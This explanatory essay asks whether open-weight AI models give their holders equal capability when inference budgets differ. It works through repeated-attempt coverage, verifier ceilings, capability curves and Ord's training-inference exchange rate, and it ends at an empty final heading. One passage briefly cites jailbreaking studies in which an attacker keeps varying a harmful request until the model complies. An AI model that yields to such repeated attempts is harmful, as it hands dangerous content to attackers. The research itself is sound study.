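# Inference Compute and Whether Open Weights Equalize Capability

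## Open weights, inference compute and what it means to be equal

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Everyone who downloads a given model gets the same file, which is one reason people expect open release to spread capability widely. But running the model costs money, and its holders, the people or organisations that run a copy on hardware they own or rent, differ greatly in how much they can spend.

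Suppose a small research group that rents a server and a company with a data centre both have a copy of the same language model, and both give it the same hard programming problem. The research group can use up to a million tokens on the problem, and the company can use up to a billion. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Whether the two have the same capability depends on how much the extra tokens help with that problem, and on what "the same" means.

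### The file and the cost of running it

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that then determine how the model responds to any input. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. It distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training pipeline private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe required by the formal definition of open source. The weights alone are still enough to run the model, and a developer who has released them cannot recall the copies, whereas a closed model can be opened later.

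Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Its file is about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, and even the compressed version is far too large for a home computer with a consumer graphics card. Tse and colleagues conclude from such requirements that, for the largest open-weight models, the risk of misuse by people with few resources is smaller than the word "open" suggests, and that most of the misuse risk comes from well-resourced actors.

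Once the weights file is loaded, running the model takes further computation. Running a trained model is called inference. The model passes the text so far through its weights, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Each repetition takes computation, so inference compute (also called test-time compute), the computation used to run a trained model on a task, grows roughly with the number of tokens. A large model needs more arithmetic per token than a small one, but this difference doesn't arise when two holders run the same file in the same way.

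Evaluators usually set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt or on one task. Five attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens each add up to a budget of 50 million for the task. Some evaluators count only the tokens the model writes, while others also count the tokens it reads. When reading counts, an agent that rereads its own history at every step can use up most of its budget that way. The budget ratio is one holder's token budget divided by another's. It is 1,000 for the company and the research group.

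### Ways of spending tokens

A holder can spend tokens serially, on one longer attempt, or in parallel, on several independent attempts at the same task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that a long attempt gives the model room to explore and fix its mistakes, while several short attempts raise the chance that one of them succeeds. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, ten independent tries will include a success about 65% of the time, and fifty tries more than 99%. Coverage, often written pass@k, is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves.

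Someone who generates many attempts at a problem still has to find the successful one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes the parallel use of inference compute as two steps, generating a set of candidates and then selecting one. Selection can fail even when the set contains a correct answer. A verifier is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a set of unit tests for a program, a proof checker or another model. Someone who has the weights but no verifier can take the most common answer, which works for an exam question with a numerical solution but hardly at all for a long program.

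Holders also differ in the software they put around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness, though the testing literature more often calls it a scaffold. It builds the prompts, calls external tools, keeps track of what has happened and runs the model again for the next turn. A poor scaffold can waste a lot of inference compute. Evaluators therefore work to get a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. If their elicitation is weak, the score may reflect their software more than the weights.

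Inference compute became central in late 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the model o1, included a chart showing that accuracy rose steadily with the compute used per question. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the same weights scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function was used to choose among 1,000 attempts. Some of the last gain probably came from the scoring function, since OpenAI changed the selection method as well as the number of attempts.

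A programming example in the same announcement separates the two effects better. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with further programming training on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 randomly chosen candidates would have earned 156 points on average, while selecting 50 using tests and a scoring function earned 213. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with no need for selection because the contest's grader served as the verifier.

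DeepSeek-R1, which came four months after o1, was the first really capable open reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. From then on, people who downloaded open weights could also improve accuracy by generating more tokens. In early 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed this method among the main sources of the previous year's progress, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

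### The capability curve

A benchmark score measures a model's performance at one token budget. A capability curve plots the model's score on a set of tasks against its token budget, usually on a logarithmic scale. Three features of the curve matter when comparing holders. The starting level is the score at a small budget. The slope, or returns to inference compute, is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in budget. The plateau is the part of the curve where more compute adds almost nothing, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) defines as a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase.

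| Token budget per task | Flat curve | Steep curve | Plateauing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | 60% | 25% | 35% |
| 10 million | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 100 million | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| 1 billion | 61% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 billion | 61% | 85% | 60% |

With a budget of a million tokens against the company's billion, the research group trails by one point on the flat curve, 45 on the steep one and 25 on the plateauing one. If tokens become ten times cheaper and both holders raise their budgets tenfold, the ratio is still 1,000. The gap on the steep curve stays at 45 points, because when each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, the gap depends only on the ratio. On the plateauing curve it shrinks from 25 points to 5, because the research group has almost reached the level beyond which extra tokens add nothing. If both budgets had instead fallen tenfold,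 the gap on that curve would have grown to 50 points. The gap can therefore depend on where the poorer holder stands on the curve as well as on the budget ratio.

As the token budget grows, scores on real benchmarks can stay nearly flat or rise. McFadyen and colleagues found that models gained 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when the budget went from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from one million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models.

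If a measured curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI points out. A curve may also go flat because of the test. McFadyen and colleagues mention time limits and caps on the number of turns as possible causes. A holder who runs the same weights without those limits may reach a higher plateau.

### Three senses of "equal"

Equal capability can mean equal scores on ordinary tasks. Two holders of the same weights reach this when the smaller inference budget is large enough that more compute would barely raise the score. Summarising a contract or fixing a small bug may take a few thousand tokens, and a thousand times more compute would barely improve the result on each task. For such work, open weights do make their holders equal, provided that each can run the model.

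It can also mean equal reach, where the hardest task each holder can complete is the same. Reach is usually measured by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates that in cybersecurity and software work, an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's task. At those rates, the research group's million tokens would be enough only for tasks that take a person less than an hour, while the company could attempt tasks that take days.

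Two users of the same model can get nearly equal benchmark scores even though one can solve tasks the other can't. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the model solves 98 of them with under a million tokens each, while the last two take half a billion. The research group scores 98 and the company 100, which most readers of a leaderboard would call a tie. But to someone trying to break into a well-defended network, the last two tasks could be the only ones that matter.

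The remaining sense is equal volume, the same total amount of work done. Suppose the research group's server processes a billion tokens a day and the company processes a trillion, each spread over 1,000 problems. This gives the earlier budgets of a million and a billion tokens per problem. The group could match the company's usual budget on one problem by putting a whole day's tokens into it, but it would then do a thousandth of the company's work. The company could also concentrate its tokens on one problem, though a trillion tokens would take it further than a billion only if the curve is still rising beyond a billion.

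Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a user can choose to spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple task, so high performance on a few problems does not require an enormous stock of hardware. But he adds that if a model needs 100 times more inference compute per task to reach some level of performance, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. Ord also infers that inference scaling makes open weights somewhat less important overall, though others dispute this.

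A deadline limits how much computation can go into a single attempt, because the attempt produces its tokens one after another and money speeds that up only so far. The high-speed version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot AI offers through Kimi, its AI service, runs two to three times as fast as the standard one. When both holders must finish by the same date, the richer one will have to put much of a thousandfold advantage into parallel attempts, which help most where a good verifier exists.

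### The gap between holders and the gap between models

Everything so far concerns holders of identical weights, but public debate about open models is mostly about the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model, which its developer offers only as a service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in days. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on an index that combines many tests. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model on 3 December had 368 points.

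Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, and its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten on private ones. One would expect this difference if developers of open models tune them to well-known tests.

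These lags mostly describe a holder with plenty of compute, because published comparisons tend to run each model at a generous setting; the scores that 问舟 lists for K3.1 Pro come from its "max" mode. They don't measure how far apart two holders of K3.1 Pro are. A holder with a small budget is held back by both the weaker model and the lack of compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 70% at a large budget, the best open-weight model 62% at the same budget, and the same open-weight model 45% at a small one. The holder with the small budget is then 25 points behind the frontier, with 8 points due to the weaker model and 17 to the smaller budget. If the closed model scores 53% at the small budget, someone running the open weights at the large budget is ahead of a customer using the closed model at the small one.

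Generating more tokens can partly make up for weaker weights. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to perform as well. It also found that models with more training compute score higher at any given level of inference compute, and that performance eventually levels off, so a holder of weaker weights cannot count on closing the whole gap by using more inference compute. Customers of closed models have unequal access to inference compute, much as holders of open ones do. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the versions of its models that use the most inference compute.

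## The mathematics of spending more on the same weights

The company in the earlier example can use a thousand times as many tokens per problem as the research group. How much the extra tokens help depends on how likely the model was to solve the problem without them. The simplest case to work out is using them for parallel attempts at a single task.

### Repeated attempts at one task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

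coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one attempt takes a million tokens, the research group can make one attempt and the company a thousand. At p = 1%, the group almost certainly fails and the company almost certainly succeeds, a gap of 99 percentage points in their success rates. At p = 50%, the gap is 50 points, and the group could remove nearly all of it by paying for ten attempts. At p = 0, the two are equal because no number of attempts helps. The gap is widest on tasks that the model can solve but rarely does.

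If tokens become ten times cheaper, the group can make 10 attempts and the company 10,000. The gap nearly disappears at p = 50% and shrinks to 90 points at p = 1%. But at p = 0.01% it grows from under 10 points to 63, because the company now has about a 63% chance of success while the group's chance is still only about 0.1%. Whether cheaper tokens narrow the gap therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

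The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the holder can always recognize a success. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that the result depends almost entirely on these two assumptions. The second is much harder to satisfy, but independence holds fairly well. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by Pythia models, a family of small open research models, at 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires.

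### From one task to a whole benchmark

A benchmark's coverage is the average of this formula over its tasks. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives too high a result whenever tasks differ in difficulty, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a measured example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. Coverage calculated from the solve rates on individual problems is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

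The spread of difficulty also changes the shape of the curve. On a single task, each extra attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same factor. On a whole benchmark, it often takes a doubling of the attempts to cut the unsolved share by a constant factor, which is a power law. Earlier researchers had found this pattern in mathematics and in jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps varying a harmful request until the model complies. (Strictly, they found it in the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the unsolved share once that share is small.)

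Schaeffer and colleagues explained why the unsolved share of tasks falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k. Let p be a task's probability of being solved in one attempt, and let f(p) be the density of tasks at each p. After k attempts, the unsolved share is the integral of (1 − p)^k · f(p) from p = 0 to p = 1. For large k and small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is around 1/k or less, so only tasks with very small p contribute much to the integral. If the density near zero behaves like C·p^(α−1), where C and α are positive constants, the integral is about C·Γ(α)·k^(−α), where Γ(α), the gamma function at α, is also a constant. The power law arises because k attempts solve most tasks with p well above 1/k and few of those well below it, and the share of tasks below 1/k is proportional to k^(−α).

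If a benchmark's tasks have p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), so half the tasks remain after one attempt, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99. By contrast, a single task with p = 50% would have a 99.8% chance of being solved within nine attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in coverage requires this kind of tail of very hard tasks. Consistent with this, jailbreaking attempts on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. They succeeded on every prompt within the sampling limit, the prompts had no tail of nearly impossible cases, and the success rate rose faster than any power law. It is less clear why so many benchmarks do have the tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers choose tasks with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers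 take more interest in results that follow a tidy law. If so, the power law partly reflects how benchmarks are designed and which results attract interest, and real work need not follow it.

Where it does hold, multiplying the attempts by R multiplies the unsolved share by R^(−α). With α = 0.3, a thousandfold advantage in attempts leaves the company with about an eighth as many unsolved tasks as the research group. If the group leaves 40% unsolved, the company leaves 5%. A tenfold price fall would halve both figures, to 20% and 2.5%. The company would still have about an eighth as many failures, but the gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to 17.5. Neither figure can fall below the share of tasks with p = 0.

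### The gap on a logarithmic curve

Over a limited range of budgets, capability plotted against the logarithm of the token budget can be close to a straight line. This can happen when the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds the same number of solved tasks.

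Write the score as S = a + b·log10(B), where B is the token budget and b is the returns to inference compute. If the richer holder has budget B₁ and the poorer one B₂, the gap between them is

S₁ − S₂ = b·log10(B₁) − b·log10(B₂) = b·log10(B₁/B₂).

The gap doesn't depend on the constant a or the absolute size of the budgets, so the gap on the steep curve in the earlier table stayed at 45 points when tokens became ten times cheaper.

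When prices fall equally for everyone, the gap starts to narrow once the richer holder reaches a plateau. Suppose the score follows S = −38 + 12·log10(B) until it reaches 70%, then stays there. One holder spends $10 per task and the other spends $1,000.

| Price per million tokens | Token budgets per task | $10 holder | $1,000 holder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 million and 100 million | 34% | 58% | 24 points |
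| $1 | 10 million and 1 billion | 46% | 70% | 24 points |
| $0.10 | 100 million and 10 billion | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| $0.01 | 1 billion and 100 billion | 70% | 70% | 0 |

When the price falls from $10 to $1, each holder gains 12 points and the gap stays the same. At $1 the richer holder has reached the plateau, so further price drops help only the poorer one. The gap closes completely only after the price falls by another factor of 100, which is the ratio between the two budgets.

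On the sloping part of the curve, only a change in the ratio changes the gap. If ten poorer holders pooled their money for one task, they would gain 12 points on the richer holder, as much as they would from a tenfold price cut that applied only to them. The calculation also covers only one fixed set of tasks. If both holders move to harder tasks, where the plateau begins at a larger budget, the gap can reopen.

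### Recognising a right answer

Coverage turns into usable answers only with a verifier. A holder without one can take a majority vote, but the model's most common answer may be wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include a right answer about 97% of the time, but making more attempts only makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. If the model's mistakes were scattered over dozens of answers, the right one would win. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses in which voting accuracy is 20.5% if they all agree and 97.8% if they all differ, even though the same responses are right in both cases. A wrong answer seems to be the most common one often when small models attempt hard science questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowers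 their accuracy on most of these questions.

Iyengar reports that with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage climbs to 98% while majority voting levels off near 43%. According to Bay and Yearick, a vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts. So when nobody can check the answers, parallel spending gives a company with a thousand attempts little advantage over a group with thirty.

Many verifiers are useful but imperfect, and accept some wrong answers. Suppose the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the holder hands in one of the accepted answers at random. A given attempt passes with probability q = pt + (1 − p)f, and an answer that has passed is right with probability pt/q. Iyengar derives the chance of handing in a right answer after N attempts:

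success = (pt/q) · (1 − (1 − q)^N).

As N grows, (1 − q)^N shrinks to zero, so success approaches pt/q and never exceeds it. For the earlier task with p = 1%, and a verifier that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred, success is 1% after one attempt, 9.2% after ten, 44% after a hundred and 50% after a thousand. The verifier's errors barely affect a holder who makes ten attempts, but a holder who makes a thousand succeeds only about half as often as with a perfect verifier.

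When the verifier accepts every right answer and p is small, the ceiling is roughly p/(p + f), so a high success rate requires f to be well below p. This is hard to achieve when successes are rare, which is also when a large budget matters most. At p = 0.01%, the verifier must pass fewer than one in 10,000 wrong answers for the ceiling to exceed 50%. A proof checker can meet that requirement, but ordinary unit tests often can't.

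Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had higher rates of false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the original tests. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model of the time, even with unlimited resampling.

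They then added a penalty for false positives. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if compute was free. Easy tasks are usually solved early, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. A first attempt yields a correct program 56% of the time and a false positive 11% of the time. If the tests reject two attempts, the task is almost certainly a hard one, and the third attempt yields a correct program 15% of the time and a false positive 21% of the time.

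These models and exercises are old, and the exercises are easy by current standards. The experiments also covered only programming, with tests written by people. Newer models and better tests can change the height of the ceiling, but any verifier that keeps accepting some wrong answers will still impose one.

A holder of the weights can also spend compute on verification, for example by asking several models to judge each answer. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of math problems, were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Someone with a good test suite may therefore get more out of the weights than someone with a larger budget and a poor test suite, and publishing the weights does not distribute the test suites.

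### Longer attempts

Serial spending needs a different mathematical model, because later steps build on earlier ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) treats reasoning as a search through the skills that a model learned in training. In the simplest version, a task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step the model finds and correctly applies the next skill with probability r, and every step uses the same number of tokens. A failed step wastes tokens but loses no progress. Applying all m skills takes m/r steps on average, and the model completes the task if it does so before the token budget runs out. With m = 1, the chance of success within T steps is 1 − (1 − r)^T, which is the coverage formula.

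Suppose a task needs five skills and r is 20%, so it takes 25 steps on average. A single attempt succeeds 3% of the time with 10 steps, 58% with 25 and 98% with 50. If the holder splits the 50 steps into five separate attempts of ten, at least one succeeds only 15% of the time. With ten attempts of five steps, that falls to 0.3%. An attempt of four steps can never succeed, however many times the holder repeats it. Under these assumptions, a holder limited to short attempts cannot make up for that by making many of them.

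Success on a single task goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain over a fairly narrow range of compute budgets. Averaging these steep curves over tasks of different lengths and difficulties can produce accuracy that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare their model's curves with published AIME results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and find the same trend. They chose round, plausible parameter values, so the match shows that the theory can produce the observed shape but is weak evidence that models reason this way.

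The theory's most important assumption is perfect memory. Real models lose track of long texts and build on their own errors. In the extreme case, where one early mistake ruins everything after it, the paper shows that the holder should put the whole budget into parallel attempts. The theory also assumes that r stays the same from step to step and that a perfect verifier chooses among parallel attempts. Even with perfect memory, the token count understates the compute used in a long attempt. Each new token requires computation over all the earlier ones, so compute eventually grows with the square of the attempt's length.

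### Which tasks gain most

Zhao argues that extra inference compute helps most when the base model has middling skill, because a weak model mostly repeats its failures and a strong one has little left to gain. The claim is qualitative, with no theorem or data behind it, and Zhao adds that the returns vary with the task, the verifier and how the compute is used.

With independent attempts and a perfect verifier, going from one attempt to k raises coverage by (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k, which is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1. The gain is greatest at p = 23% when k is 10, at 4.5% when k is 100, and at 0.7% when k is 1,000. "Middling" is therefore a misleading word for large budget ratios, since a thousandfold advantage helps most on tasks that the model would almost always fail in a single attempt.

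*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) offers a partial check of the formula. It groups the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, by how often the model solved them, and compares the gains from using 15 to 20 times as much compute. Accuracy rose 2.2 points from 94.4% on easy questions, 8.5 points from 53.0% on medium ones, and 9.0 points from 8.4% on hard ones. The group with the lowest starting accuracy gained most, as the formula predicts, but its gain was much smaller than predicted. Fifteen independent attempts at p = 8.4%, with a perfect verifier, would add about 65 points. Much of the difference probably comes from imperfect selection and from questions in the hard group that the model almost never solves.

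Better weights also help some holders more than others. Suppose a new release raises p on a task from 1% to 1.1%. The chance of solving the task rises by 0.1 percentage points for a holder who can run one attempt, and by about 3.5 points for a holder who can run 99. A holder who can run a thousand gains almost nothing, because its chance was already close to 100%. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues prove a general version for reasoning steps, showing that when the chance of success per step is r, a small improvement in r helps most if the holder can run about 1/r − 1 steps.

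## Arguments that inference costs divide or level the holders of open weights

A thousandfold budget advantage can add 99 percentage points on one task and nothing on another, so the mathematics alone doesn't show how unequal the holders of open weights are in practice. Researchers who have studied the economics disagree about how far capability keeps rising with run-time spending and how long a given capability stays expensive.

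### When the user pays instead of the trainer

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues that inference costs divide users. In Ord's account, a developer who improves a model by training it with more compute pays once, and anyone who later downloads the weights gets the benefit for free. If the improvement instead comes from generating more tokens at run time, the holder of an open-weight model has to pay for it on every task.

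In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord called this "bring your own compute". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that if 99% of the compute behind an AI system's work goes into training, a developer who publishes the weights has already paid for nearly all of it, but if 99% goes into running the model, the holder of the weights still has to pay for nearly all of it.

Free weights, whether released or stolen, are worth less when each task needs more inference compute. Ord imagines that training compute stays at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone running the model as widely as its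 developer does.

Once extra inference improves answers, richer users can also buy a better assistant. Ord quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola. AI was similar for a time, when about a dollar a day bought anyone the best assistant available.

In the interview, Ord also considered how inference scaling might make open weights matter more. A holder with a great deal of compute could get far more out of public weights than anyone expected at release. He wasn't sure this was important, because such a holder could have trained its own model. But the figures in his essay suggest that training costs far more than running a few answers with heavy inference. He assumes that a GPT-4-level model has about 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Compute is roughly parameters times tokens, so training takes about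 10^25 units and one answer takes 10^15. An answer with 10,000 times the usual inference takes 10^19 units, a millionth of the training compute, so someone who needs only a few such answers doesn't need a developer's budget.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord offers a rule of thumb for how much the extra spending is worth:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

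Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and run with 10,000 times the usual inference. That is an increase of four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Under the rule, it is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model should perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

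The 0.7 represents a range, since Ord's sources suggest that a tenfold increase in inference often helps as much as increasing pre-training by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. At the ends of that range, the model in the example would perform like one trained with 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

Under the same rule, the company with a thousand times the research group's token budget gains an advantage of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 126 times the training compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* says that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. If the rule held over the whole range, the company's copy would therefore perform about one model generation ahead of the research group's, even though both use the same weights.

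Under this rule, replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 27 times as much inference. The holder's bill rises by less, because a model with ten times the training compute is usually about three times as large and costs about three times as much per token. Each task therefore costs eight or nine times as much with the smaller model as with the better-trained one. This is close to the tenfold figure Ord used in the interview. He supposed that developers might reach some future level of capability through inference instead of 10,000 times more training, in which case a system that would have cost $1 an hour could cost $10,000 an hour.

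Ord took the exchange rate from a 2021 study of the board game Hex by Andy Jones and from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote in 2023. These are not independent, since Villalobos and Atkinson reused and extended Jones's work. They also analysed AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generated many candidate programs for each competition problem. When it could submit only ten candidates, about 28 times more inference made up for ten times less training compute, and beyond that point extra candidates stopped helping. From such cases they estimated what would be possible with models like GPT-4:

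| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or very concrete skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap verification and cheap parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

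Ord's example works only if extra inference can replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Only the last row of the table has a trade-off that large, and Villalobos and Atkinson had seen such trade-offs only in programming and formal mathematics. On most language tasks, the company's thousandfold advantage in inference compute would be worth about ten times the training compute instead of 126 times.

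Even the last row is uncertain, because Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending a fitted curve over twice the range of their data, and they said they had low confidence in the result. On an easier mathematics benchmark, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. They also couldn't quantify chain of thought, the written reasoning on which later models spend most of their tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates a 25-fold exchange rate for newer models. This is close to the 27-fold rate in Ord's rule, though the underlying token counts give a rate nearer 14-fold.

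Ord acknowledges that gains from inference compute level off, but he expected developers to extend them to higher levels of compute. His evidence is a chart in which OpenAI's o3 was still improving at 10,000 times the compute used by o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Because the two models have different weights, the chart doesn't show that someone with only one model's weights could make use of a 10,000-fold increase.

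### What Ord changed by October

The October 2025 report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes a milder version of the argument Ord made in February. In February, he wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "lower the importance of open-weight models", which he changed in October to "somewhat lower". He also changed his description of what open weights could become for their users from "much less valuable" to "less valuable", and moved the level at which training might stall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

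Ord has dropped the formula. He now writes that ten times more inference can help as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, which restates the February range, and that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. He keeps the example of the 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one.

The most important addition is that someone who wants strong performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information needed for chemical or biological weapons, doesn't have to pay for inference at scale. If spending more at run time raises performance, more existing models become good enough for that person. Ord had already written in February that someone might use 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks, but he treated this as a problem for rules based on training compute and did not apply it to open weights.

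"Somewhat lower" is therefore an average over holders in very different positions. Weights that need a hundred times more inference are much less useful to a business that wants to answer millions of customer questions. But a well-funded holder with one hard problem can spend more on inference, which makes the same weights more useful and perhaps more dangerous.

### Inference that ends up in the weights

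These arguments concern inference at deployment, when someone runs a finished model. Ord distinguishes it from inference during training, in which a developer has a model work at length on many problems, keeps the best answers and trains a new model to produce them directly. The developer pays for that inference once, and the gains go into the weights. If most of the growth in inference happens during training, open weights don't lose their value.

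His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search made the program much stronger but required much more compute. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games against itself with search, trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured, then repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network alone had reached 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, about the level of a human professional. With search, the program reached 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

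Because of its training, that network would have given someone with a copy and no money for search a professional-level player for almost nothing. But that player would have been 2,130 Elo points weaker than one run by someone who could afford the search, and would have won about one game in 200,000 against it.

Ord was unsure whether the cycle would work for language models, and in October he noted that no lab had visibly succeeded with it. The first reasoning models fell short of the full cycle. According to Ord, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, slightly improved their scores at a fixed number of tokens, but most of the gain came from a new ability to use about 30 times as many tokens. Publishing the weights of such a model gives everyone this ability, but each holder still has to pay for the tokens.

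More inference compute can raise a model's score substantially. Ord reads OpenAI's chart for o1 as showing that 100 times more inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. He considers this fairly typical for benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning, but notes that scores for some combinations of model and benchmark rise more slowly or level off below 80%. On the steep part of such a curve, if one holder could spend 100 times as much on inference as another holder of the same weights, their scores would be about 60 points apart.

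### The case for convergence

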